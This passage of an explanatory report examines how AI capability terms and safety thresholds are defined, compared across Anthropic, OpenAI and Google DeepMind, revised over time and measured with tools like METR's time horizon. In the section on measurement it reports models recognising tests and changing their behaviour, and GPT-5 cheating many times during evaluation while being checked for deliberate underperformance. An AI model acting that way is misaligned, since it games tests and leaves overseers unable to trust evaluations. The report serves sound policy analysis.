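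A definition that compares a model with its rivals never needs an updated threshold, but a developer can't apply it until the model exists. Even then, the result depends on which benchmarks count and what other companies have released. An industry group can tolerate this when deciding on its members. It would be awkward in a law such as California's, which places some duties on a developer once it starts training, because a company planning a six-month run would not know whether it had those duties.

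The two kinds of rule also treat old models differently. Under the Forum's rule, Oak stopped being a frontier model because a competitor's product had been on sale for a year. But if Oak could help someone build a biological weapon in 2025, it could still do so in 2026, so a law about catastrophic harm may be right to keep covering it. The revenue limit also reduces the burden of the drift, since small companies that pass 10^26 operations have only the lighter duties.

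California's act directs the reviewers to keep "frontier model" applying to "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which implies that older models should eventually drop out of the definition. But the legislature also acknowledges in the act's findings that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

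## What do capability levels measure, and can they be compared between companies?

In AI companies' safety policies, a capability level records the company's judgement that a model has, or may have, a particular dangerous ability. A compute threshold is instead based on the amount of computation used to train a model, so it can miss a small model that performs as well as a large one. Each company defines its own levels, picks its own tests and judges its own models, so a level at one company is only a rough guide to a level at another.

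### From a described ability to a safeguard

To set a threshold, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first describes an ability. One description in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI systems that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

Next, the company tests the model, using automated tests and tests in which people attempt a task with the model's help. Staff then write up the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If they conclude that the model has the ability, Anthropic applies the safeguards planned for that threshold. These include filters that block dangerous conversations, controls on which trusted users can bypass the filters,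 and security against theft of the model's parameters.

Customers can see the safeguards in the products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work have to apply for access.

Tests often fail to settle whether a model has a given ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Anthropic had made a similar provisional decision about Claude Opus 4 that May. A model at a given level may therefore have the ability, or its developer may have been unable to rule it out.

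### Three companies' scales

Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table summarises the companies' thresholds for weapons and cyber attacks, taken from Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. "Uplift" is the help a model adds to what an attacker could already do.

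| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, lower level | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Uplift level 1: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Chemical and biological weapons, higher level | CB-2: substitutes for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or does all the technical work alone | None |
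| Cyber attacks, lower level | None | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating them from end to end | Level 1: gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyber attacks, higher level | None | Critical: breaks into many well-defended systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | None |

All three companies also track automated AI research, because a model that speeds up AI development could bring on the other dangers sooner. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much compute and use it 3 times as efficiently, a gain of 9 times. Doubling the speed would fit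 two such years into one, a gain of 81 times.

Anthropic has a fourth threshold, for AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. It covers only systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. If two companies used identical models differently, one could therefore meet the threshold while the other did not.

The companies' definitions match most closely at the lower level for chemical and biological weapons, where all three describe help for people without much expertise. But Anterola and colleagues caution that only the wording agrees. The companies also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI's lower biological level compares a model with the tools of 2021, Anthropic's higher one with the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold with a world without generative AI.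 A model that adds little to what a good chatbot offered in 2023 could still add a lot to what search engines and textbooks offered in 2021.

In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve companies. Anterola and colleagues report its count.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Accountability mechanisms | 12 of 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
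| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 |
| How often to evaluate models | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |

Three of the twelve policies had no capability thresholds, so those companies' levels cannot be compared. The count also doesn't measure how firm each commitment is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

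Those scores depend partly on judgement, and they cover companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. AI companies also have far less experience of managing risk than airlines or nuclear operators. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so inexperience does not explain all of the gap.

### Why similar cyber thresholds do not match

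Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High level for cyber attacks and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm. The difference is that OpenAI describes what the model can do, while Google DeepMind describes how much harm it adds. (OpenAI's definition mentions "existing bottlenecks", which hints at a comparison, but it sets no baseline.)

Suppose a model can carry out a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended company network, but running it costs as much as hiring a criminal to do the job. The model would probably count as High under OpenAI's definition, which covers that kind of automation. It might not reach Google DeepMind's threshold, because few criminals would have a reason to use it and the number of attacks would hardly change. To decide whether a model has reached its threshold, OpenAI can test the model on a simulated network, but Google DeepMind also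 has to estimate what attackers would have done without it.

Anthropic's policy used to include an unfinished category for cyber attacks. Version 2.2 stated that models' cyber abilities could pose serious risks, but that the exact threshold and the required safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026 without specifying either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz found it odd to exclude cyber risks, though he understood the argument that cyber attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own.

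The gap had visible results in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview were both tested on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, introduced safeguards and launched a programme to give trusted users more access. According to Anterola and colleagues, Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

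Anthropic takes precautions against cyber misuse, such as the safeguards on Fable, but no threshold in its policy requires them. An outsider therefore cannot identify a level of ability at which they must begin.

### A common minimum and a shared measurement

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all companies, together with a shared measurement procedure that outsiders could use to check it. A company could still set stricter thresholds of its own. For misuse of a model by people, they measure risk as expected harm, which they calculate separately for each type of attack:

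expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The calculation is done once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without it. The difference, added up over all types of attack, is the harm due to AI.

For example, suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the harm rises to $60 million, so the model adds $40 million. More attempts alone would have added $10 million, and a higher success rate alone $20 million. The two effects multiply, so a moderate increase in each can matter a lot.

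Anterola and colleagues' formula also multiplies the harm by an exposure factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, and lower when the developer vets users. It can be higher than 1 when anyone can download the parameters, because users can then remove the safeguards.

Companies that focus on abilities and companies that focus on harm can use this method to express their thresholds in the same unit. A test on a simulated network gives a rough estimate of P, and data on past crime can help estimate N and h.

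#### Cyber attacks: workable but uncertain

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. They chose illustrative values for the parameters, including success rates, attack volume and exposure factors. About 73% of the added cost comes from common crimes such as phishing, and they assume that AI gives defenders no help.

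They compare the result with $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53. The comparison is loose, because the law's figure applies to a single incident and theirs to a whole year. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Auditors would need data on how often impostors get through and how often users defeat the filters to judge whether any existing system for vetting users achieves that.

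The proposed minimum trigger does not depend on these dollar figures. A model meets it by completing the whole 32-step attack at least once, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts chosen in advance. No model had done so before 2026. The budget matters because models kept improving as they received more tokens, so a model that fails every time on a small budget might succeed on a larger one.

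Anterola and colleagues added a statistical condition to keep the result from depending on one lucky attempt. The lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate must be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, this happens whenever the model succeeds even once, so the condition adds no protection. A model with a true success rate of 5% would trigger the rule in about 40% of tests with ten attempts and about 79% of tests with thirty. Fixing the number of attempts in advance at least stops a company from choosing a small number to avoid triggering the rule.

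Two models had passed the lowest trigger by April 2026, so it no longer distinguishes the leading models. Anterola and colleagues therefore add higher triggers for finding unknown software flaws without human help and for breaking into well-defended targets.

#### Biology: too little evidence

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula but do not reach a number. An attacker has to succeed at a series of stages, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model supplies knowledge, which matters most in the early stages. Later stages depend on practical skill and physical materials, and researchers have no agreed way to test how much AI helps with those. A high score on a knowledge test could therefore mean a large increase in risk or almost none. The method is still useful for showing which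 evidence is missing.

#### Automated AI research: a test of speed

To assess automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure AI progress, work out its normal trend, and check whether a new model has broken that trend. They do not try to estimate harm, because faster progress could make many different dangers worse. They think this test is already usable and covers the wording of all three companies. The test is close to Anthropic's condition about doubling the speed of progress. Companies could still disagree about how to measure progress and which years to count as normal, but they would be disagreeing about the same quantity.

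### Who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold

For now, companies assign levels to their own models, much as carmakers assign SAE's driving levels to their own cars. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes self-assignment as fast but lacking independent verification. Anthropic's decisions in 2026 about its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show how much is left to judgement.

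In April Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.7 remained at CB-1 and had not reached CB-2, but acknowledged in the same document that it was hard to be confident even about CB-1. It also acknowledged that, at face value, the wording of CB-2 applied to "many models already", because they gave significant help with novel weapons. Anthropic thought this reading was too literal and expected to revise the wording, which it did on 26 May.

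Anthropic became less certain in its later decisions. In June it treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 and not CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". An outside review by MCNAIR noted that this assessment depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work and are hard for outsiders to repeat.

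In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. Teams had used the model to write research reports on test scenarios, and graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

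Mowshowitz agreed with the decision, but wanted to know what score would have changed it. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify one. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced pre-specified tests with an overall argument about the evidence, because its most accurate tests changed too often to fix in advance. That is a reasonable ground, but it means nobody outside the company can predict when it will announce that a model has reached CB-2.

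Anthropic is required to obtain a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's own leaders decide whether a model has crossed that threshold. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of reviewers, has been able to request a review in other cases.

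Anthropic has also invited reviews that were not required. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and published its original review and an updated one. The updated review anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

### Renamed and redefined levels

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since publishing the first version in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required, called AI Safety Levels. The company promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The policy's change log and the comparison by Anterola and colleagues list the main changes to the levels since then.

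| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | "AI Safety Level" now refers only to a set of safeguards, and no longer also to models |
| October 2024 | The ability of a model to copy itself and adapt becomes a reason for more testing, and no longer triggers stronger safeguards |
| March 2025 | The threshold for AI research splits into two, and a new weapons threshold covers help for state programmes |
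| February 2026 | A rewritten policy drops the unfinished cyber category |
| April 2026 | "Double the rate of progress" now clearly refers to AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
| May 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons changes from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" |
| July 2026 | Anthropic clarifies that AI progress must actually speed up to cross the research threshold |

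The first change plainly altered what "ASL-3" means. In 2023, a reader could take the term to describe a model, but since October 2024 it has described only the protections around one. Anthropic announced the revision clearly, but readers who missed it would misunderstand newer documents.

Anthropic decided on each of these changes, dated them and gave reasons for most, whereas the meanings of terms usually drift without anyone deciding to change them. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell justified revision from weakening unless companies publish change logs. Anthropic publishes one, so outsiders can judge its changes on their merits.

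The April 2026 change was reasonable. Anthropic (2026) explained that its earlier phrase about compressing two years of progress into one could mean either that researchers become twice as productive or that AI advances twice as fast. The first does not necessarily lead to the second, because progress also depends on compute.

The July change has larger consequences. Suppose AI capabilities would improve 3-fold a year without AI tools but improve 9-fold with them. The tools have doubled the speed, since two years of 3-fold improvement also gives 9-fold. But if 9-fold a year was already the normal rate, the threshold is not met. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway progress, which a steady rate does not suggest. Someone more worried about how much research depends on AI could reasonably prefer to compare against progress without AI tools.

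The choice matters because the figures are close to the threshold. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and perhaps by as much as 3 times. He objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic had admitted in February that ruling out that a model had crossed its earlier threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

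The May change to the weapons threshold is the hardest to judge. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording covers models that can replace experts so scarce that only a few hundred exist in the world. Mowshowitz objected that the new version covers only this route to a weapon. But the revision also widened the threshold by including events comparable in severity to COVID-19, whereas the old version required potential damage "far beyond" that.

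In June, a few weeks after the revision, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is close to the wording of the old threshold, which also required more severe damage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic says its models may give significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

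The revision seems justified, because Anthropic had announced the problem with the old wording in April, before it released Mythos 5, and a threshold that many models already meet is of little use. But "below CB-2" meant something different in June than in April, and the company changed the wording just as its models were approaching the threshold. It could have removed most of the doubt by publishing its judgement of Mythos 5 under both versions.

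Removing the cyber category is harder to justify as a clarification, because no new wording replaced it. The February rewrite also changed what follows when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right, but the company now promises less when a model crosses a threshold with the same description.

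Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. The law does not set the thresholds in that framework, so a company that rewrites them also changes what the state can fine it for.

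## Why is a capability term harder to fix than a unit?

An AI company that rewords a capability threshold can reach a different verdict on the same model from the same test results, whereas a disk maker that redefines a unit does not change how many bytes a drive holds, which any customer can count. Poor measurement explains part of this difference. The rest comes from the duties attached to the terms, the speed at which models change, and the value judgements in words such as "safe", and better tests would not remove all of those.

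### Procedures that other laboratories can repeat

Since 2019 the SI has defined the kilogram by fixing the value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics, and any well-equipped laboratory can build a balance that uses this definition to measure mass. Before that, the kilogram was defined by a metal cylinder in a vault at Sèvres. Metrologists compared the cylinder with its official copies and found that their masses had drifted apart by about 50 micrograms in a century. They could detect such a small change only because they had a careful, documented way of comparing the cylinders.

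AI researchers have been less strict about their measuring instruments. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) borrowed the metrologists' definition of a measurement procedure, which is a description detailed enough for someone else to carry out the measurement. Changing the procedure, even by rewording the guidelines, creates a new instrument. They applied this standard to WS353, a popular set of 353 word pairs for testing whether a program judges similarity as people do. Thirteen people had rated every pair, sixteen others had rated only 200 of them, and the set came with no instructions for scoring a program against the ratings.

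Tests of current models can differ in many more ways, including the wording of the prompt and how much computing the model may use. The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, can matter more than the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with a neutral harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Both scores are genuine, but the neutral one is better for comparing companies, and the higher one is probably a better guide to danger, since a determined attacker would also build a good harness.

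Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem that does not arise when weighing flour. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour in response. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had to check whether the model was doing badly on purpose. An automated review of the model's written reasoning made this look unlikely, but also found that the model had cheated many times (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

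### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the nearest thing to a unit of capability. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the steps. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It chooses a harness on a small practice set, runs the model six times on every task in a larger set, and has people check suspicious successes for cheating. Then it fits a curve:

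log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects how able the model is, and β is how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. A model with α = 3 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2^5 = 32 minutes but an 80% horizon of only about 6.5 minutes, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

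The time horizon is easy to misread. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works, and METR's agents usually finish much faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean the model has an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

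*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, much faster than the roughly seven months METR (2026) estimated for 2019 to 2025. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

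The full title of the November report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that METR keeps running out of tasks that models fail, and it needs enough of them to find the length at which a model fails half the time. Most tasks in the original measurements took contractors eight hours or less. METR enlarged the set in January 2026, but in its next progress report it described the new set as "nearly saturated" (METR 2026). In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

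Longer tasks take more labor to time. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to 108 hours in a little over seven months. Timing four people on one task of that length would take 432 hours of skilled work. *BRIDGE* (2026) objects that METR's method needs a new human study for every benchmark, and proposes predicting human times from how difficult the models find each task. That would take less labor, but somebody would still have to check the predictions on tasks longer than any that people have been timed on.

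The other reason is that much valuable work has no automatic score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. High scores elsewhere don't show that a model can do such work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work and none met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of capabilities.

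Statisticians have also found that equal proportional increases in METR's time horizon don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR had assumed that a task's difficulty for a model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR also had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value.

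*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how far uncertainty in the human completion times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anything from about 12 to 62 hours. An error of that size matters little for estimating how fast AI is improving, but it could leave unclear whether a law that took effect at 24 hours applied to a given model.

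Outsiders could do these reanalyses because METR publishes its data and code, but they cannot repeat the whole measurement because some of the tasks are private. A model trained on the solutions would score higher without being more capable. Publishing the definition of the metre does not distort measurements of length in this way.

### When a shared word costs more than it is worth

Two small games with invented payoffs show why companies' incentives differ between a unit and a capability term. In the first, a disk maker and a software company each decide whether "GB" will be decimal or binary. Each cell gives the disk maker's gain, then the software company's.

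| | Software company: decimal | Software company: binary |
|---|---|---|
| **Disk maker: decimal** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Disk maker: binary** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The companies prefer different outcomes, but both would rather match than not, and once they match, neither gains by switching. A standards body only has to point to one of the matching cells. It can still fail if the companies start out mismatched. The software company, which is roughly in Microsoft's position, would gain 2 by changing to decimal, but it will stay where it is if rewriting its old programs costs 3.

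In the second game, two AI developers, Large and Near, each choose between a shared definition of a dangerous capability and a definition of their own. If both choose the shared definition, each gains 2 because customers and regulators can compare them. Any developer whose model meets its chosen definition has duties that lower its payoff by 5. Large's model meets any definition by a wide margin. Near's model falls just inside the shared definition and just outside Near's own. Large's payoff is listed first.

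| | Near: shared | Near: own |
|---|---|---|
| **Large: shared** | −3, −3 | −5, 0 |
| **Large: own** | −5, −5 | −5, 0 |

Near does better with its own definition whatever Large does. Large has the duties either way and would like both to use the same definition, but it can't bring that about alone. If Large uses the shared definition, Near will join it only if the duties cost less than 2 or if using its own definition brings a penalty of more than 3. The table leaves out effects on the public, whom the duties are supposed to protect.

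Companies have mixed motives about whether a term should apply to them. "Frontier" is flattering in an advertisement, and American phone carriers stretched "4G" to cover their networks. Companies gain an incentive to avoid a definition once a law or policy places burdens on those it covers.

Much can depend on a close judgement about whether a capability threshold has been met. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research requires AI progress to have doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. METR's report on October 2026 estimated that progress had reached about that speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, which puts a doubling in the middle. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating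 AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets the same report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and had not seen the unredacted version.

An interval that wide is consistent with either reading, and outsiders have little evidence to help them choose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic, whose duties depend on the answer, therefore holds most of the evidence.

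A measure can be fixed even when the stakes are high. In early modern Europe, landlords who collected rent in grain gained from a bigger bushel, and the historian Witold Kula describes in *Measures and Men* how bushels grew. Governments eventually imposed uniform measures by law and employed inspectors to check them. In France this took decades after the metric system became law in 1795, even though everybody could see what a bushel was.

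### Definitions tied to something that moves

A term such as "frontier model" covers different models over time because the best models keep improving. Metrologists had a milder version of this problem with the second, which they defined as a fraction of the day until they found that the Earth does not turn at a steady rate. In 1967 the CGPM redefined the second using the radiation of caesium atoms, which does not drift in that way.

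Drafters of AI terms can describe a fixed ability instead of a rank. "Can complete this 32-step attack on a simulated network" will mean the same in 2030 as it does now, however many models can do it by then. Progress in the field is therefore a weaker objection to capability levels than to "frontier model".

A capability term is harder to fix than a unit partly because the model can change after it is tested. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that reliability normally means getting the same result from repeated measurements of an unchanged object. AI systems change with new data and fine-tuning, and their performance varies with context. Even a model with fixed parameters can become more capable when someone writes a better harness for it. A company that correctly places a model below a threshold in June may be wrong about it by December.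 The remedy is to record which version, tools and budget a result applies to, and to test again when they change. Manufacturers already recalibrate instruments on a schedule, though few instruments change as quickly as AI products.

### What "safe" adds to a test result

"The model refused 94% of harmful requests" describes a result, while "the model is safe enough to release" also contains a judgement about it. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat a claim as normative, meaning it contains such a judgement, if its authors use it to argue for releasing a model, for placing it above or below a threshold, or for the adequacy of its safeguards. They observe that AI companies' most important claims are normative and are often the hardest for outsiders to check.

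The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that the proper use of some concepts, such as art and democracy, "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Such a concept must express approval of an achievement with several parts that people can reasonably rank differently. New circumstances must also be able to change how people understand it. Gallie imagined a sports championship that goes to the side that plays best, with no score to settle it. One team's supporters admire speed and another's strength, and each group sincerely calls its own team the champions.

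Much of this applies to "safe". One person worries most about weapons, another about fraud, and a third about models that evade human control, so they can read the same test results and rank two models differently. Another of Gallie's conditions fits badly. Rival users must all accept the authority of an original example, as rival artistic schools may look back to the same tradition, and AI has no such example of a safe model.

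David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) offers a way to tell how much of a disagreement is about words. The parties stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree about anything that was part of the original dispute. If they don't, the dispute was usually verbal. In an example Chalmers borrows from William James, a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. The argument ends once they replace "goes round" with either "passes to the north, east, south and west of it" or "passes its front, side and back".

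The kilobyte dispute ends if the disputants give up the word, because everyone agrees about the number of bytes. If the disputants over "frontier model" give up the phrase, they can agree that one model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that another scores higher, but they may still disagree about which developer should report to the government. Giving up the word "safe" leaves even more disagreement. Two people could agree that releasing a model adds one chance in 10,000 of a disaster each year and still disagree about whether to release it. Chalmers thinks that some disagreements cannot be restated in simpler terms, and that the moral "ought" is a likely source of them.

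A regulator can still fix a word like "safe" for its own purposes. Aviation authorities require that a failure that would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The authorities chose that number rather than discovering it, and manufacturers accept it because they cannot sell airliners without certification. A body needs the right to make such a choice on other people's behalf, and skill at measurement alone does not give it that right.

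### Temperature was once vague too

The best counterargument is that early thermometers were no better than AI tests are now. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang tells their history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). People began with only the sensations of hot and cold. The first instruments, thermoscopes, could show which of two things was hotter but not by how much. To add numbers, makers needed fixed points, and they tried the temperatures of blood, melting butter and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. Even the boiling point of water was unreliable, because it varied with the vessel.

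The next problem was that thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water but not in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read about 44 and one filled with water about 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly, an experimenter needed to know the true temperature, which seemed to require a thermometer that was already accurate.

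In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault avoided this problem by checking only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, so that it no longer depended on any one substance, and experimenters used the theory to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, in which scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one and then use the better one to correct the first.

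AI measurement resembles the thermoscope stage of thermometry. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI has no measure with even steps like those of the Celsius scale, so one more point does not always mean the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian have done something like Regnault's work by finding where the scale is uneven and re-marking it. Welty and colleagues asked benchmark makers to report precision and resolution, as instrument makers do. Perrier calls for a theory of AI measurement that combines metrology with psychometrics, the study of traits such as intelligence that researchers must infer from test answers. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) covers new standards for reporting evaluations and for the outside organisations that run them. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose confidential review of evidence too dangerous to publish. Under their proposal,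 anyone who could not allow even that would lose the right to conclude that a model is below a threshold.

These efforts could plausibly remove many of the measurement problems. Testers could agree on a standard harness, report their error margins and let a trusted laboratory rerun private tests. But "capability" may never become one quantity as temperature did. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a separate scale for each kind of work is more likely. That would suit safety policies well enough, since their thresholds already separate biology from cyber attacks.

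Measuring beyond the range of existing instruments is riskier. Chang describes how the potter Josiah Wedgwood used the shrinkage of clay to measure furnace temperatures far above the range of mercury thermometers. He put the melting point of silver at 4,717 °F, but the modern figure is 1,763 °F. METR faces a similar risk whenever it extends its scale to longer tasks, and it has months to find its mistakes, while Wedgwood's successors had decades. The history of temperature measurement doesn't help with models that recognise tests. Better methods may solve that problem, or more capable models may make it worse.

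Better measurement will not remove the conflict over duties. It may even make duties easier to avoid, because a developer that knows exactly where a threshold lies can stop just short of it. It also will not settle how much risk from an AI model is acceptable, just as accurate thermometers have not settled the much less serious question of how warm an office should be.

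## Who defines AI terms now, and how quickly can a definition be changed?

The IEC, which published the word "kibibyte", also writes the main international vocabulary of AI, together with ISO, through a joint subcommittee called SC 42. The standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022), defines terms for companies, governments and non-profits to use. Because it is a terminology standard, it places no requirements on products.

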